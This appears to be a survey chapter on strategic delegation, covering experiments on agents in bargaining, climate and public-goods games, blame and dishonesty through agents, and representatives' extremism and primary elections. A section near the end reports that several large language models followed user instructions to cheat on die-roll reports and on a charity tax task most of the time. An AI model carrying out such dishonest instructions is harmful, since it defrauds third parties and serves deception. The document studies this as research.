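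The delegate must instead have changed how people saw the offer. Responders often refuse low offers they find insulting, even though this costs them money. They may resent the proposer less when a delegate makes the offer, much as the staff of a struggling firm blame the restructuring officer. Huck and colleagues suggest that a third player makes the game seem more competitive, which may bring behaviour closer to the theory's prediction that proposers make low offers and responders accept them.

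In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, responders who used an unobserved delegate earned less because proposers expected the delegate to be softer than the responder. One likely reason is that a responder's pride is at stake when she answers for herself. A proposer may offer her $4 for fear that she would angrily refuse $2, but he may think that a delegate would accept the $2. She then loses the threat of refusal by using a delegate.

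Delegates can also make more generous offers than their principals would. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the work. Offers were significantly higher when proposers had to use an agent than when proposers made the offers themselves, contrary to several earlier studies. Choy and colleagues conclude that the outcome can depend on the responder's power to refuse and on the agent's contract.

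The agent's pay and the responder's right to refuse might both affect the offer. Suppose an agent earns $1 if the responder accepts his offer and nothing otherwise. A low offer puts his fee at risk, while the proposer gets all the benefit if the responder accepts it. The agent will therefore offer more than the proposer would like. If the responder could not refuse, a low offer would not put the agent's fee at risk.

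Delegates can also make bargaining less efficient. In *Bargaining Through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) ask why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in a laboratory nearly always find an efficient deal. They argue that in real negotiations, agents usually negotiate on people's behalf. When they added agents to their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially.

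Pairs of tough delegates may have blocked good deals, as in the buyer and seller example. But agents can also cause losses by pursuing their own interests, even if nobody chose them to be tough, so greater inefficiency alone does not show that toughness was the cause.

### Why owners avoided aggressive contracts

Huck and colleagues tested the theory of sales bonuses under favourable conditions. In their experiment, 72 students played owners and managers in markets with two competing firms. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both contracts before the managers chose how much to produce, so secrecy couldn't undermine the commitment. In this setting, the theory predicts that both owners will offer the bonus.

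Owners offered the bonus only 18% of the time when the same two firms competed throughout. When firms met a new rival each year, the figure was 16% if managers chose output four times a year and 27% if they chose it once. In the first two versions, owners offered the bonus less often as the experiment went on, so experience did not lead them to the predicted choice.

The bonus failed because rival managers produced more than predicted. Managers without a bonus who faced a manager with one made 21 to 23 units on average, instead of the predicted 16. The managers they faced made 24 to 26 units instead of 28. The next table compares predicted and actual profits in the version with fixed rivals. The approximate figures in the first and last rows are calculated from average output, and the last row covers only four cases.

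| Contracts | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has a bonus | 400 each | about 420 each |
| One firm has a bonus | 450 with it, 260 without | 293 with it, 272 without |
| Both firms have a bonus | 290 each | about 265 each |

An owner whose rival offered no bonus therefore lost more than 100 points by offering one. Even when her rival offered a bonus, she did slightly better without offering one. Huck and colleagues found that the plain contract was the better choice in all three versions, whatever the other owner did. The owners who avoided aggressive contracts were responding sensibly to how the managers played.

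A manager lost very little by resisting. If his rival made 28 units, he earned 33 points by cutting his output to 16 and 31 points by keeping it at 20. Keeping it at 20 also reduced the rival owner's profit from 450 to 350. Huck and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a dislike of earning less than others. They suggest that the theory might predict behaviour better if the firms had different costs, because some inequality would then be unavoidable.

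Commitment helps only if the other side would rather give way than fight back. Responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment demanded much less than they could have, perhaps because they were wary of the other side fighting back.

### Electing climate negotiators

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2016) studied a game in which fighting back was much more expensive. Each of 630 students received €40 and could pay some of it into a climate fund over ten rounds. Students kept the rest if their group paid in at least half of its money; otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it.

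The researchers ran 15 groups of six people and 15 groups of 18 in which each person decided how much to contribute. They divided another 15 groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, and each country had a representative who decided how much of its €120 to contribute. Every group played the game three times. The researchers picked the first representatives at random, and the countries elected representatives before the second and third games. Candidates wrote pledges saying how they would play.

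A country's fair share was €60. A representative could try to pay less through an extortionate strategy, which means contributing less than the others while ensuring that they are better off covering the shortfall. An extortioner does this consistently from one game to the next. The table shows what each country can expect to keep if one representative will pay only €40, whatever the others do.

| Payment by each of the other five countries | Group's total | Kept by the tough country | Kept by each other country |
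|---|---|---|---|
| €64 | €360, target met | €80 | €56 |
| €60 | €340, target missed | €8 on average | €6 on average |
| €40 | €240, target missed | €8 on average | €8 on average |

The other five are better off paying an extra €4 each than insisting on equal shares. But if every representative is equally tough, as in the last row, nobody covers the shortfall and they probably all lose their money.

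Game theorists first described such strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player and takes most of the gain. The Max Planck Society's *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* (2016) mentions an earlier experiment in which people accepted losses to punish extortioners, and extortion did badly in the long run. People may tolerate extortion more in the climate game because resisting it endangers all their remaining money.

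Voters showed some preference for tough representatives. The representatives they re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those they replaced. After the second game, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Winners were also more likely than players as a whole to have pledged to pay less than a fair share, but this difference was significant only after the second game. Representatives generally kept their pledges, and 34 of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election stayed selfish.

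Most votes went to candidates whose pledges about the job matched the voter's own, so these voters did not necessarily choose representatives unlike themselves. Players whose own pledges were selfish gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates and 10% to fair ones. Players whose pledges were fair gave 79% of their votes to fair candidates and about 15% to selfish ones.

But a voter's own pledge may already have been strategic. In the first game, the randomly chosen representatives contributed significantly less, relative to the target, than people in the groups of six who were playing for themselves. Representing others seems to have made people tougher. A student who would have paid her full share when playing for herself may have pledged to bargain hard for her two compatriots, and then voted for someone who pledged the same.

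Selfish players earned more than fair ones over the three games, but electorates did worse collectively when representatives played for them. In the first game, only a third of the groups with representatives met the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. Over all three games, the groups with representatives also contributed significantly less relative to the target.

Fair representatives improved with practice, fully covering the shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups in the first game and in 10 in the third. In the groups of 18 where everyone decided for themselves, fair players did so in only 7 groups in the third game. Representatives may therefore do better than a large group of people deciding for themselves, although the difference in how often the two kinds of group met the target was not statistically significant.

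Milinski and colleagues argue that the extortioners made others contribute more. The number of groups that met the target is weak evidence for this, because a group with any selfish members can succeed only if the others cover the shortfall. Fair players may also have contributed more just because they had learned how costly failure was. Better evidence is that by the third game, fair representatives contributed more in groups with more selfish ones, which they had not done in the first game.

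The Max Planck Society describes the outcome as one in which everyone wins, though the extortioners win far more. That is true compared with missing the target, but if every country had paid its fair share, the group would have met the target without extortion.

### Electing a leader who decides for everyone

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) found that voters favoured generous leaders. The 216 participants played in groups of nine, and each person received 100 tokens a round. Every token paid into a common fund became 1.35 tokens, which the group shared equally. The contributor got back only 0.15 of a token for each token paid, so each person had a strong incentive to let the others pay.

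In 16 of the 24 groups, members elected a leader from the group each round to set everyone's contribution. The leader could set different amounts for different members, and nobody could overrule the decision. The table shows what three possible decisions were worth.

| Who pays in all their tokens | Leader's earnings | Other members' earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 135 | 135 |
| Everyone except the leader | 220 | 120 |
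| Only a minority of four | 160 | 160 in the majority, 60 in the minority |

A voter who cares only about money would most like to lead the group and exempt herself from paying. If she can't win, she gets 135 tokens under a leader who makes everyone pay, but only 120 under one who exempts himself. Even a selfish voter therefore has reason to prefer a leader more public-spirited than herself, to avoid being exploited. This isn't strategic delegation, because no outsider changes his behaviour in response to the choice of leader.

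Before the first election, the members had played five rounds without a leader, and voters could see each person's average contribution. In that election, 42% of voters chose themselves. Of those who voted for someone else, 48% chose the highest contributor and 12% chose the lowest. The highest contributor won in 10 of the 16 groups.

Contributions then stayed above 85% on average through the twentieth round in the groups with leaders, but fell to about 1% in the groups that had neither leaders nor a chance to talk. Leaders made everyone pay in full in 73% of their decisions, and exempted only themselves in 7%. Leaders who had contributed the least in the early rounds made everyone pay in full 17% of the time, compared with about 80% for other leaders.

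Voters re-elected 93% of leaders who had just made everyone contribute in full, 60% of those who had exempted a bare majority, and 30% of those who had exempted only themselves. In one group, the leader used the chat to propose that five members pay nothing and keep voting for the same leader, and four others agreed. Their exemptions came entirely at the expense of the remaining members, who were too few to outvote them.

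Hamman and colleagues also ran a version in which each person could opt out of the leader's authority and still share in the fund. Groups then contributed only 11% of their tokens if they couldn't talk beforehand, and 60% if they could. The elected leader had worked so well in the first experiment partly because nobody could opt out.

### Leaders who face other groups

Countries that negotiate over fish or the climate have no common leader. Kocher, Tan and Yu (2014), in *Providing global public goods*, reproduced this situation in Munich with 126 students divided into 14 societies. The incentive to contribute was almost the same as in Hamman and colleagues' experiment, but each society consisted of three groups of three. In eight of the societies, each group elected a delegate every three rounds to decide how much each of its members would contribute.

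Everyone received 20 points a round. Each point contributed became 1.5 points, split equally among all nine people. If everyone contributed all their points, each person ended the round with 30. If one group contributed nothing while the others contributed everything, its members ended with 40 points each and everyone else with 20.

The delegates treated their own voters well, and 85% of their decisions required the same payment from all three members. Contributions fell from about 60% of the available points to about 35% over 18 rounds, but they averaged 48%, much higher than the 10% in societies without delegates.

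When a group had contributed more than the society's average, its delegate reduced her contribution in the next round by about 0.8 of a point for each point above the average. Delegates whose groups had contributed less than the average increased theirs, but by only about 0.5 of a point for each point below it. Voters were also less likely to re-elect a delegate who had contributed more than the other delegates, which gave delegates another reason to contribute less.

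Contributions fell partly because delegates shared the cost fairly within their groups. A delegate who cared only about her own earnings would have paid nothing herself and made the other two members pay everything, since each point they paid brought her a sixth of a point at no cost. If all three delegates had done this, contributions would have stayed at 67%. A delegate who shared the cost equally and cared only about her group would have had it pay nothing, because its three members together got back only half a point for each point they paid.

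This explains much of the contrast with the leaders in Hamman and colleagues' experiment. A leader who made all nine members pay turned each token into 1.35 tokens for the people who had elected her. In Munich, two thirds of the benefit went to people who could not vote for the delegate. The comparison is not controlled, because the experiments also differed in their voting rules, the length of a leader's term and whether players knew when the game would end.

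The Munich and climate games also differ in how the other groups responded to a low payment. The climate game had a target, so one country's low payment gave the others a reason to pay more, making contributions strategic substitutes over that range. In Munich there was no target, and delegates who had paid more than average cut back. A tough delegate could save her voters money in the current round, but she gave the other groups no reason to make up the difference. The Munich voters who replaced generous delegates may therefore have been trying to avoid being exploited, with little prospect of getting more from the other groups.

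## How acting through an agent or a machine changes people's fairness and honesty

The delegates in the Munich and climate experiments played against other groups, so a voter could have wanted a tough delegate in order to influence those groups. To learn whether delegation by itself changes what people ask for, researchers use tasks in which a tough delegate can't win concessions. One is the dictator game, where one player divides some money and the recipient has to accept the split, so a greedy delegate has no more power over the recipient than a greedy principal would.

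Some people will do through an agent what they would be ashamed to do in person. Delegation may increase moral distance, which is the separation a person feels between herself and the harm her choice causes. She may then choose a selfish or dishonest delegate without any strategic aim, and an observer could mistake this for strategic delegation.

### Agents who share less

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either divided money with a recipient or hired agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

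Competition for clients can make agents less generous even if no principal tells them to be. Suppose three agents each divide $10 between the principal who hires them and a recipient, and earn a fee each time. One gives recipients $4, one gives $2 and one gives $1. A principal who kept $6 with the first agent may try the second, and then the third. The generous agent loses his clients and can win them back only by sharing less, so after a few rounds all three may be giving recipients almost nothing. Each principal has only switched to an agent whose results she liked better, and each agent can tell himself that he is doing what his clients want.

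Agents sometimes share more than principals who decide for themselves. In *Deciding to Delegate*, Ezquerra and Kujal (2019) let people choose whether to divide money themselves or have an agent do it. Nearly half kept the decision, and they gave recipients less than agents did and less than people did in an ordinary dictator game, where nobody can delegate. The most selfish people apparently kept the decision, perhaps because they feared that an agent would be more generous. A principal would not have this fear if she could keep hiring until she found an agent as selfish as herself.

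### Who gets the blame

An agent can also protect the principal from other people's anger. *Decision Initiation, Decision Implementation, and the Allocation of Decision Rights* (Sloof and von Siemens, 2015) distinguishes delegating for this protection from delegating to find someone willing to carry out an unpopular or immoral decision, the motive that Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber studied.

Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame in groups of four students in Zurich. One student, the dictator, could divide 20 points equally or take 9 for himself and give 9 to a second player, which left 1 for each of the two recipients. In some versions he could also leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The table shows the average losses after an unfair split.

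| How the unfair split came about | Points the dictator lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the dictator could not have chosen it himself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The dictator left the choice to a computerised die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A dictator who chose the unfair split himself kept an average of 4.73 of his 9 points. If he delegated, the second player chose the unfair split 40% of the time, and the dictator then kept an average of 7.69. The other 60% of the time, he kept about 4.76. Delegating earned him 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points equally himself.

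Avoiding punishment was an important motive for delegating, and experience strengthened it. Only 17% of dictators delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when a recipient could. In a version with ten rounds, the delegation rate rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

But when punishment was possible, delegation changed who made the unfair choice more than how often it was made. About 38% of groups ended with the unfair split when dictators had to decide themselves, and about 39% did when dictators could delegate. Most delegates chose the equal split, perhaps because they would have been blamed for the unfair one. Without punishment, unfair splits rose from 65% to 80% when dictators could delegate, but this may be chance because each version had only about 35 groups.

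Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people blame each player according to how much his move raised the probability of the unfair split. Based on the students' actual choices, this probability was about 39% before anyone moved and 40% after the dictator delegated. A second player who then chose the unfair split raised it to 100%, so by this measure he bears about 98% of the responsibility. The measure explained punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or the players' intentions. But recipients punished the dictator more than it implies, giving him a quarter of the two players' total punishment after a delegated unfair choice.

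The version with the die is the closest of these to delegating to a machine. The die had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split, the same as the human delegates, but the dictator lost more than twice as many points when the die chose it as when a human delegate did. If people regard an AI system as like a die, its user will escape less blame than someone who hires a lawyer. But people may not regard it that way, because an AI system appears to make its own choices.

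Even an agent with no choice can draw blame away from the principal. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) compared two ways a dictator could leave a recipient with nothing. He could keep $10 instead of sharing it, or take the $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share. An onlooker who could punish only the dictator punished him less when he used the intermediary. Under the probability measure, the dictator would be fully responsible, since the intermediary could not have prevented the result. Coffman concludes that people judge an act by its direct consequences. An intermediary also reduced the rewards people received for giving to charity.

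Delegation can also reduce the delegate's own resentment. In Sloof and von Siemens's experiment, a manager could choose a project or let the worker choose. When workers could carry out a project badly and a bad choice of project would hurt them a lot, managers let them choose 72% of the time, compared with 39% when workers had no control over how well they did it. Workers put in an effort of 5 to 6 out of 10 when a fully informed manager had chosen the project that was best for the manager. They put in about 9 on the same project when they had chosen it themselves, knowing less about the alternatives. A manager may therefore delegate to get better work, a motive that doesn't apply to someone using a machine.

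### Programming a machine in advance

In 2018 Celso de Melo and colleagues reported that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) describes this work, which covered several tasks, including negotiation. De Melo and colleagues had found in 2016 that people could be fairer through a representative when they were anonymous, so a wish to look good doesn't fully explain the effect.

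Their explanation is that people who program an agent have to decide in advance and in general terms. Someone who receives an offer of $2 out of $10 may respond in anger or take the money on impulse. Someone who programs an agent has to decide beforehand how it should respond to offers of $2, $4 and $5, and this may lead her to ask what a fair division would be. But some psychologists argue that distance from the other person could have the opposite effect, because it makes his feelings easier to ignore.

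Mell and colleagues asked whether the fairness extends to honesty. They had people rate 17 negotiating tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In the first study, 741 Americans imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house, either themselves or by programming an agent to do it. Those with an agent accepted deceptive tactics somewhat more readily, with an average rating of 4.17 compared with 3.86.

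The difference came mainly from inexperienced negotiators. Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those with more experience were more willing to deceive. Experience made no significant difference among those who imagined programming an agent, because the novices in that group were almost as willing to deceive as the experts.

A second study, with 173 people, found a difference of nearly the same size, 4.00 compared with 3.74, but it was not statistically significant in this smaller group. The deception scale includes hiding one's real bottom line and showing disgust at an offer, as well as misrepresenting one's interests. Participants rated withholding information at about 5 out of 7 and misrepresentation below 4, so a higher score on the scale doesn't necessarily mean that people would have an agent lie.

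In the third study, 190 people gave instructions for their own agent, then spent ten minutes negotiating with a computer agent that they believed represented another participant. Some faced a tough agent that opened by demanding nearly everything, and others a fair one. Afterwards they could revise their instructions. Willingness to deceive fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had met a fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had met a tough one. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups was. The tough agents never lied or withheld information. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

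This third study shows that one tough counterpart can change the instructions people give their agents, even when the next counterpart may be someone else. Because everyone in the study programmed an agent, it can't show whether people are more deceptive through an agent than when they act directly.

### Explicit rules and vague goals

A person can tell an agent exactly what to do or give it a goal and let it work out how. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the choice between these affects honesty. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

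One group reported the rolls themselves. The others gave instructions to a simple program in one of three ways:

| How people acted | What they had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Enter a false number | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | State a false number to report for a given roll | 75% |
| Chose examples to train the program | Pick a set in which some reports were higher than the rolls | 50% |
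| Set the program's goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | 15% |

Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that she has ordered a lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit also makes the program report false numbers, but she can tell herself that she asked only for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that people feel less guilty about cheating when they can deny to themselves that they asked for it.

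The 15% figure somewhat overstates the dial's effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. A person with mild doubts about accuracy also counted as a cheat if she moved it one notch. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the dial's labels.

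In a second experiment, about 600 people could choose between reporting the rolls themselves and using the program. About half used the program, whichever way they had to instruct it, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment. People therefore cheated more when they were given a vaguer form of instruction, but they did not seek one out in order to cheat.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a goal. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, close to the rate among those who wrote rules. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be requests for some cheating, so some people either hid their intentions or wrote something more suggestive than they meant. There was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from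 a human agent.

### Whether the agent obeys

A principal who orders a lie still needs an agent willing to tell it. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people, who were paid to follow them, and to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Nearly all agents, human or machine, obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, many of the people reported the true rolls, even though this reduced their pay. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction to cheat 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 98% of the time.

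When Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for machines, the machines still complied and many of the people still refused, so the difference didn't come from how the instructions were phrased.

In a further experiment, dishonesty took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared income going to the Red Cross. They told machine agents to declare 82.9% of it on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference was small but statistically significant, though outside readers could see no difference in the instructions. The machines complied less often than in the die task, carrying out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions.

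Köbis and colleagues also tested whether adding a warning would make the models refuse. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of them in the die task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. This is hard in practice, because a developer would have to foresee each kind of lie a user might want. Developers have since replaced all four models, so current systems may comply more or less often.

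Principals can also get a dishonest agent by choosing one, without giving any instructions. In a supplementary study, people picked an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is much like hiring agents who share less, and voters choose a representative by his record in the same way.

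In each of the two experiments with written instructions, participants tried both doing the task themselves and delegating it. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### What makes the results differ

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems affect each other, leaves open whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The findings look less contradictory when one compares what people were doing in each experiment.

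De Melo and colleagues studied how people treated someone else. A person who writes a general rule for dividing money has to consider what the other side should get, so fairness can influence her. In the die task, nobody visible loses when she cheats, so thinking in general terms gives her less reason to be honest. A negotiation falls in between, because there is a person on the other side but many people regard some deception as a normal part of negotiating.

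Deciding in advance can't be enough to make people behave better. People who wrote rules for the die task decided ahead, in general terms and with time to think, but they were less honest than people who reported ten rolls in a row themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this difference, and deniability doesn't explain it well, since the rules spelled out the lie. One possible reason is that people who write a rule don't have to tell any of the lies themselves.

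Vague instructions matter most when the agent interprets them in the principal's favour. A generous human agent given a vague instruction may choose a fairer division than the principal would have. The people who kept the decision in Ezquerra and Kujal's experiment may have feared this. The profit dial, by contrast, controlled a program that only raised the numbers.

The threat of punishment gives people another reason to use an agent, but it can also restrain the agent. Nobody in the die task could punish anyone, but Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates knew that the recipients would blame them and mostly chose the equal split. A machine has no money to lose, so the threat can work only through its user or developer.

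These effects can occur alongside strategic delegation when there is another party to influence. Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers may have earned more through a delegate because responders blamed them less for low offers. If a buyer tells an AI system only to get the lowest price, it may mislead the seller, even though she never decided to lie or thought about how the seller would respond.

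## Telling strategic choice apart from other causes of extreme representatives

Someone may hire a greedy agent for strategic reasons, or only to avoid doing something unpleasant herself. It is similarly hard to tell why elected representatives are extreme. If voters choose representatives for their effect on other legislators or foreign governments, a legislature may well be more extreme than its electorate. But this can also happen if committed partisans choose the nominees, if moderates don't stand, or if moderate voters pay little attention to candidates' positions. Part of the measured gap between legislators and voters may also come from how researchers measure it.

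Suppose a district's median voter stands at 4 on a seven-point scale and its representative stands at 6. All of these explanations fit that gap, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

### Who votes in primaries

In the United States, most candidates for Congress must first win a party primary. Only people already registered with the party can vote in a closed primary. If they hold stronger views than other voters, they may nominate someone far from the district's median. In the usual models, they risk losing the general election this way only because they can't be sure what the wider electorate will want. If they knew, they would do better to nominate a moderate who was certain to win.

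In *Primary Election Systems and Representation* (1998), Gerber and Morton tested this on members of the US House elected from 1982 to 1990. They used members' ratings from 0 to 100 by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, and estimated each district's views from its presidential votes. For each party, the table compares members from states without closed primaries to those from states with them, after allowing for the district's views, region and other factors.

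| Type of primary | Who can vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-closed | Party members, plus independents or new voters | 7 points more moderate | 9 points more moderate |
| Open | Anyone, in one party's primary | 3 points more moderate | 3 points more extreme |
| Blanket or nonpartisan | Anyone, for any party's candidate in each race | 14 points more moderate | 12 points more moderate |

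The result for Republicans in open primaries contradicts the theory, and the last row depends on only three states. When Gerber and Morton used a measure based on a wider range of votes, the pattern was similar, but only one type of primary had a statistically significant effect. They also compared different states, which may elect different kinds of politicians for reasons other than their type of primary.

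In *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?*, McGhee, Masket and colleagues compared newly elected state legislators before and after changes in primary rules. State parties made 22 such changes between 1992 and 2010. The rules had little consistent effect on how extreme the legislators were. The largest moderating effect was 0.22 on the paper's ideological scale, for Democrats in open primaries, while the gap between the parties in a typical state was 0.96. After the Supreme Court struck down the blanket primary in 2000, Alaska, California and Washington had to adopt more restrictive rules, but only California's Democrats then elected more extreme legislators.

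More recent evidence is more favorable to reform. In a top-two primary, all candidates compete on one ballot and the leading two go on to the general election, even if they belong to the same party. Grose (2020), in *Reducing Legislative Polarization*, found that House members elected this way between 2003 and 2018 were less extreme than members from closed primaries. Open primaries had a smaller effect in the same direction. But only three states used the top-two system, and two of them adopted it by popular vote, so voters there may already have wanted more moderate politicians.

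Hill (2015), in *Institution of Nomination and the Policy Ideology of Primary Electorates*, questions the assumption behind these comparisons that closed primaries attract a more polarised electorate than open ones. If mostly the same people vote under either rule, opening a primary will change little, even if primary voters pull candidates away from the centre. Voters may also fail to use the choice a reform gives them. Ahler, Citrin and Lenz (2016), in *Do Open Primaries Improve Representation?*, ran an experiment during California's 2012 top-two primary. McGhee and colleagues report that it found limited voting across party lines and general confusion about where the candidates stood.

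Primaries may therefore explain some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't support attributing most of it to them. Even a large effect wouldn't explain why primary voters choose as they do. Suppose the district stands at 4, the median voter in its Republican primary at 5.5, and the nominee at 6. The primary accounts for the distance from 4 to 5.5, but not for the last half point. Strategic delegation predicts a representative more extreme than the voters who choose him, so a test has to measure the views of primary voters as well as those of the district.

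### Candidates and inattentive moderates

Voters can choose only from the candidates who run. In *Do Moderate Voters Weigh Candidates' Ideologies?*, Adams, Engstrom and colleagues (2013) asked well-informed residents of 155 House districts to place their candidates in the 2010 elections on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The average Democrat was rated 2.5 and the average Republican 6.1. While 27% of voters placed themselves at the midpoint, every Republican was to the right of it and all but three Democrats were to the left. A moderate who votes for a candidate at 6 may have had nobody closer to vote for.

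As in Besley and Coate's model, a moderate may stay out of a race because she expects to lose and campaigning is expensive. But a shortage of moderates does not fully determine who wins. In 2022 Alaska elected its legislature through a primary that sent four candidates to a general election, where voters ranked them. Wright, Reilly and Lublin (2025), in *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform*, found that more extremists ran than before, yet the winners were more likely to be centrists. The finding comes from one election in one state, so other changes in Alaskan politics could have contributed to the result.

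Moderate voters may also do little to reward moderate candidates. Adams and colleagues surveyed 20,000 registered voters and found that liberals and conservatives favoured the candidate closer to them, while moderates showed no such tendency. Suppose a voter at 4 on a left-right scale has a 50% chance of voting Republican when the Democrat stands at 2.5 and the Republican at 6. If she weighed ideology as much as liberals and conservatives did, that chance would rise to about 64% when the Republican moved to 5. The estimate for moderates implies no gain. Ignorance of the candidates' positions doesn't fully explain this, because the difference remained among people who correctly placed the Republican to the right of the Democrat.

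A politician can move away from the centre without losing many moderates, who may elect him without wanting a tougher representative. The study can't show how moderates would treat a genuine centrist, because hardly any were on the ballot.

Party loyalty protects extreme candidates too. If 70% of a district always votes for the same party, whoever wins that party's primary will win the seat. Grose argues that a top-two primary weakens this protection because the general election may be between two members of the dominant party. Voters then have to choose on some other basis, such as the candidates' positions.

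Some politicians may misjudge their voters. Ahler and Broockman's *The Delegate Paradox* found that, on the bills it examined, House Democrats voted with the majority of their constituents 69% of the time and House Republicans 52%. Such mistakes could explain some of the disagreement, but so could conviction or pressure from party leaders. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to ask politicians what they think their voters want.

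Fear can change which policies voters themselves want, as may have happened in Israel after terrorist attacks. If researchers measured voters' views before an attack, a hawk elected afterward would look more extreme than his voters even if he shared their new views exactly.

### When a faithful representative looks extreme

A representative can also appear extreme because he does what most of his voters want. Ahler and Broockman call this the delegate paradox. They illustrate it with five people from the California district of Adam Schiff, a Democrat. These five were the median voters in a 2009 survey about bills that Congress voted on that year. Yes is always the liberal answer.

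| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Children's health insurance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Economic stimulus | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Clean energy | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Health care reform | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Liberal answers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

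Each voter gave three or four liberal answers. Schiff voted yes on all five bills, so he looks more extreme than any of them. But he agreed with the majority every time, and with 72% of the individual answers. A more moderate representative might have opposed the stimulus. With four liberal votes she would look like a typical constituent, but she would agree with only 68% of their answers. (Ahler and Broockman print 64%, but the answers in their table come to 68%.)

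A representative who follows the majority on every issue can be more extreme than any of the voters. Suppose five voters each take the liberal side on three of five issues and the conservative side on two, but they differ over which, so that every issue has three liberals and two conservatives. The representative will take the liberal side on all five issues, while each voter does so on only three.

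Ahler and Broockman repeated the exercise for the whole House, using nearly 240,000 survey responses and 40 votes in Congress. Representatives who followed their district's majority on every vote would still have looked much more polarised than their districts. Actual members were even more polarised, especially the Republicans, so the paradox accounts for only part of the gap.

An experiment suggests that voters care more about individual issues than about a politician's overall ideology. Ahler and Broockman asked 1,240 Americans for their views on 27 issues. Two months later, 513 of them chose between pairs of invented politicians, each with positions on four issues picked at random. They tended to choose the politician whose overall ideology was closer to their own. But ideological closeness no longer predicted the choice after controlling for how many more issues one politician agreed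 with the voter on than the other did.

A voter may choose a candidate who looks more extreme than she is because she agrees with him more often than with the other candidates. She benefits even if nobody else changes their behaviour, so this isn't strategic delegation. A researcher who compared only overall scores could easily mistake it for strategic delegation.

*What Would Delegates Do?* (2019) replies that the paradox holds only in some districts, and is strong where most people lean the same way but each holds a few of the other side's views. In an evenly divided district, the majority may be liberal on some issues and conservative on others, so a representative who follows it will have a mixed record. In a district of ideological purists, the voters are already as consistent as their representative. The paradox therefore can't explain why competitive districts have extreme representatives.

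It may still matter there in combination with primaries. The same paper finds that a legislator who followed the majority of his own party's voters on every issue would be just as extreme as actual legislators. He might look more extreme than most of those voters while siding with most of them on each issue.

### When candidates select themselves

Even if voters choose strategically, the candidates they want may not stand. Aytimur, Boukouras and Schwager (2015), in *The Citizen-Candidate Model with Imperfect Policy Control*, studied a government that must compromise with an outside power it can't remove, such as foreign lenders. In their model, policy is an average of the two sides' positions, weighted by their influence, as when parties share power.

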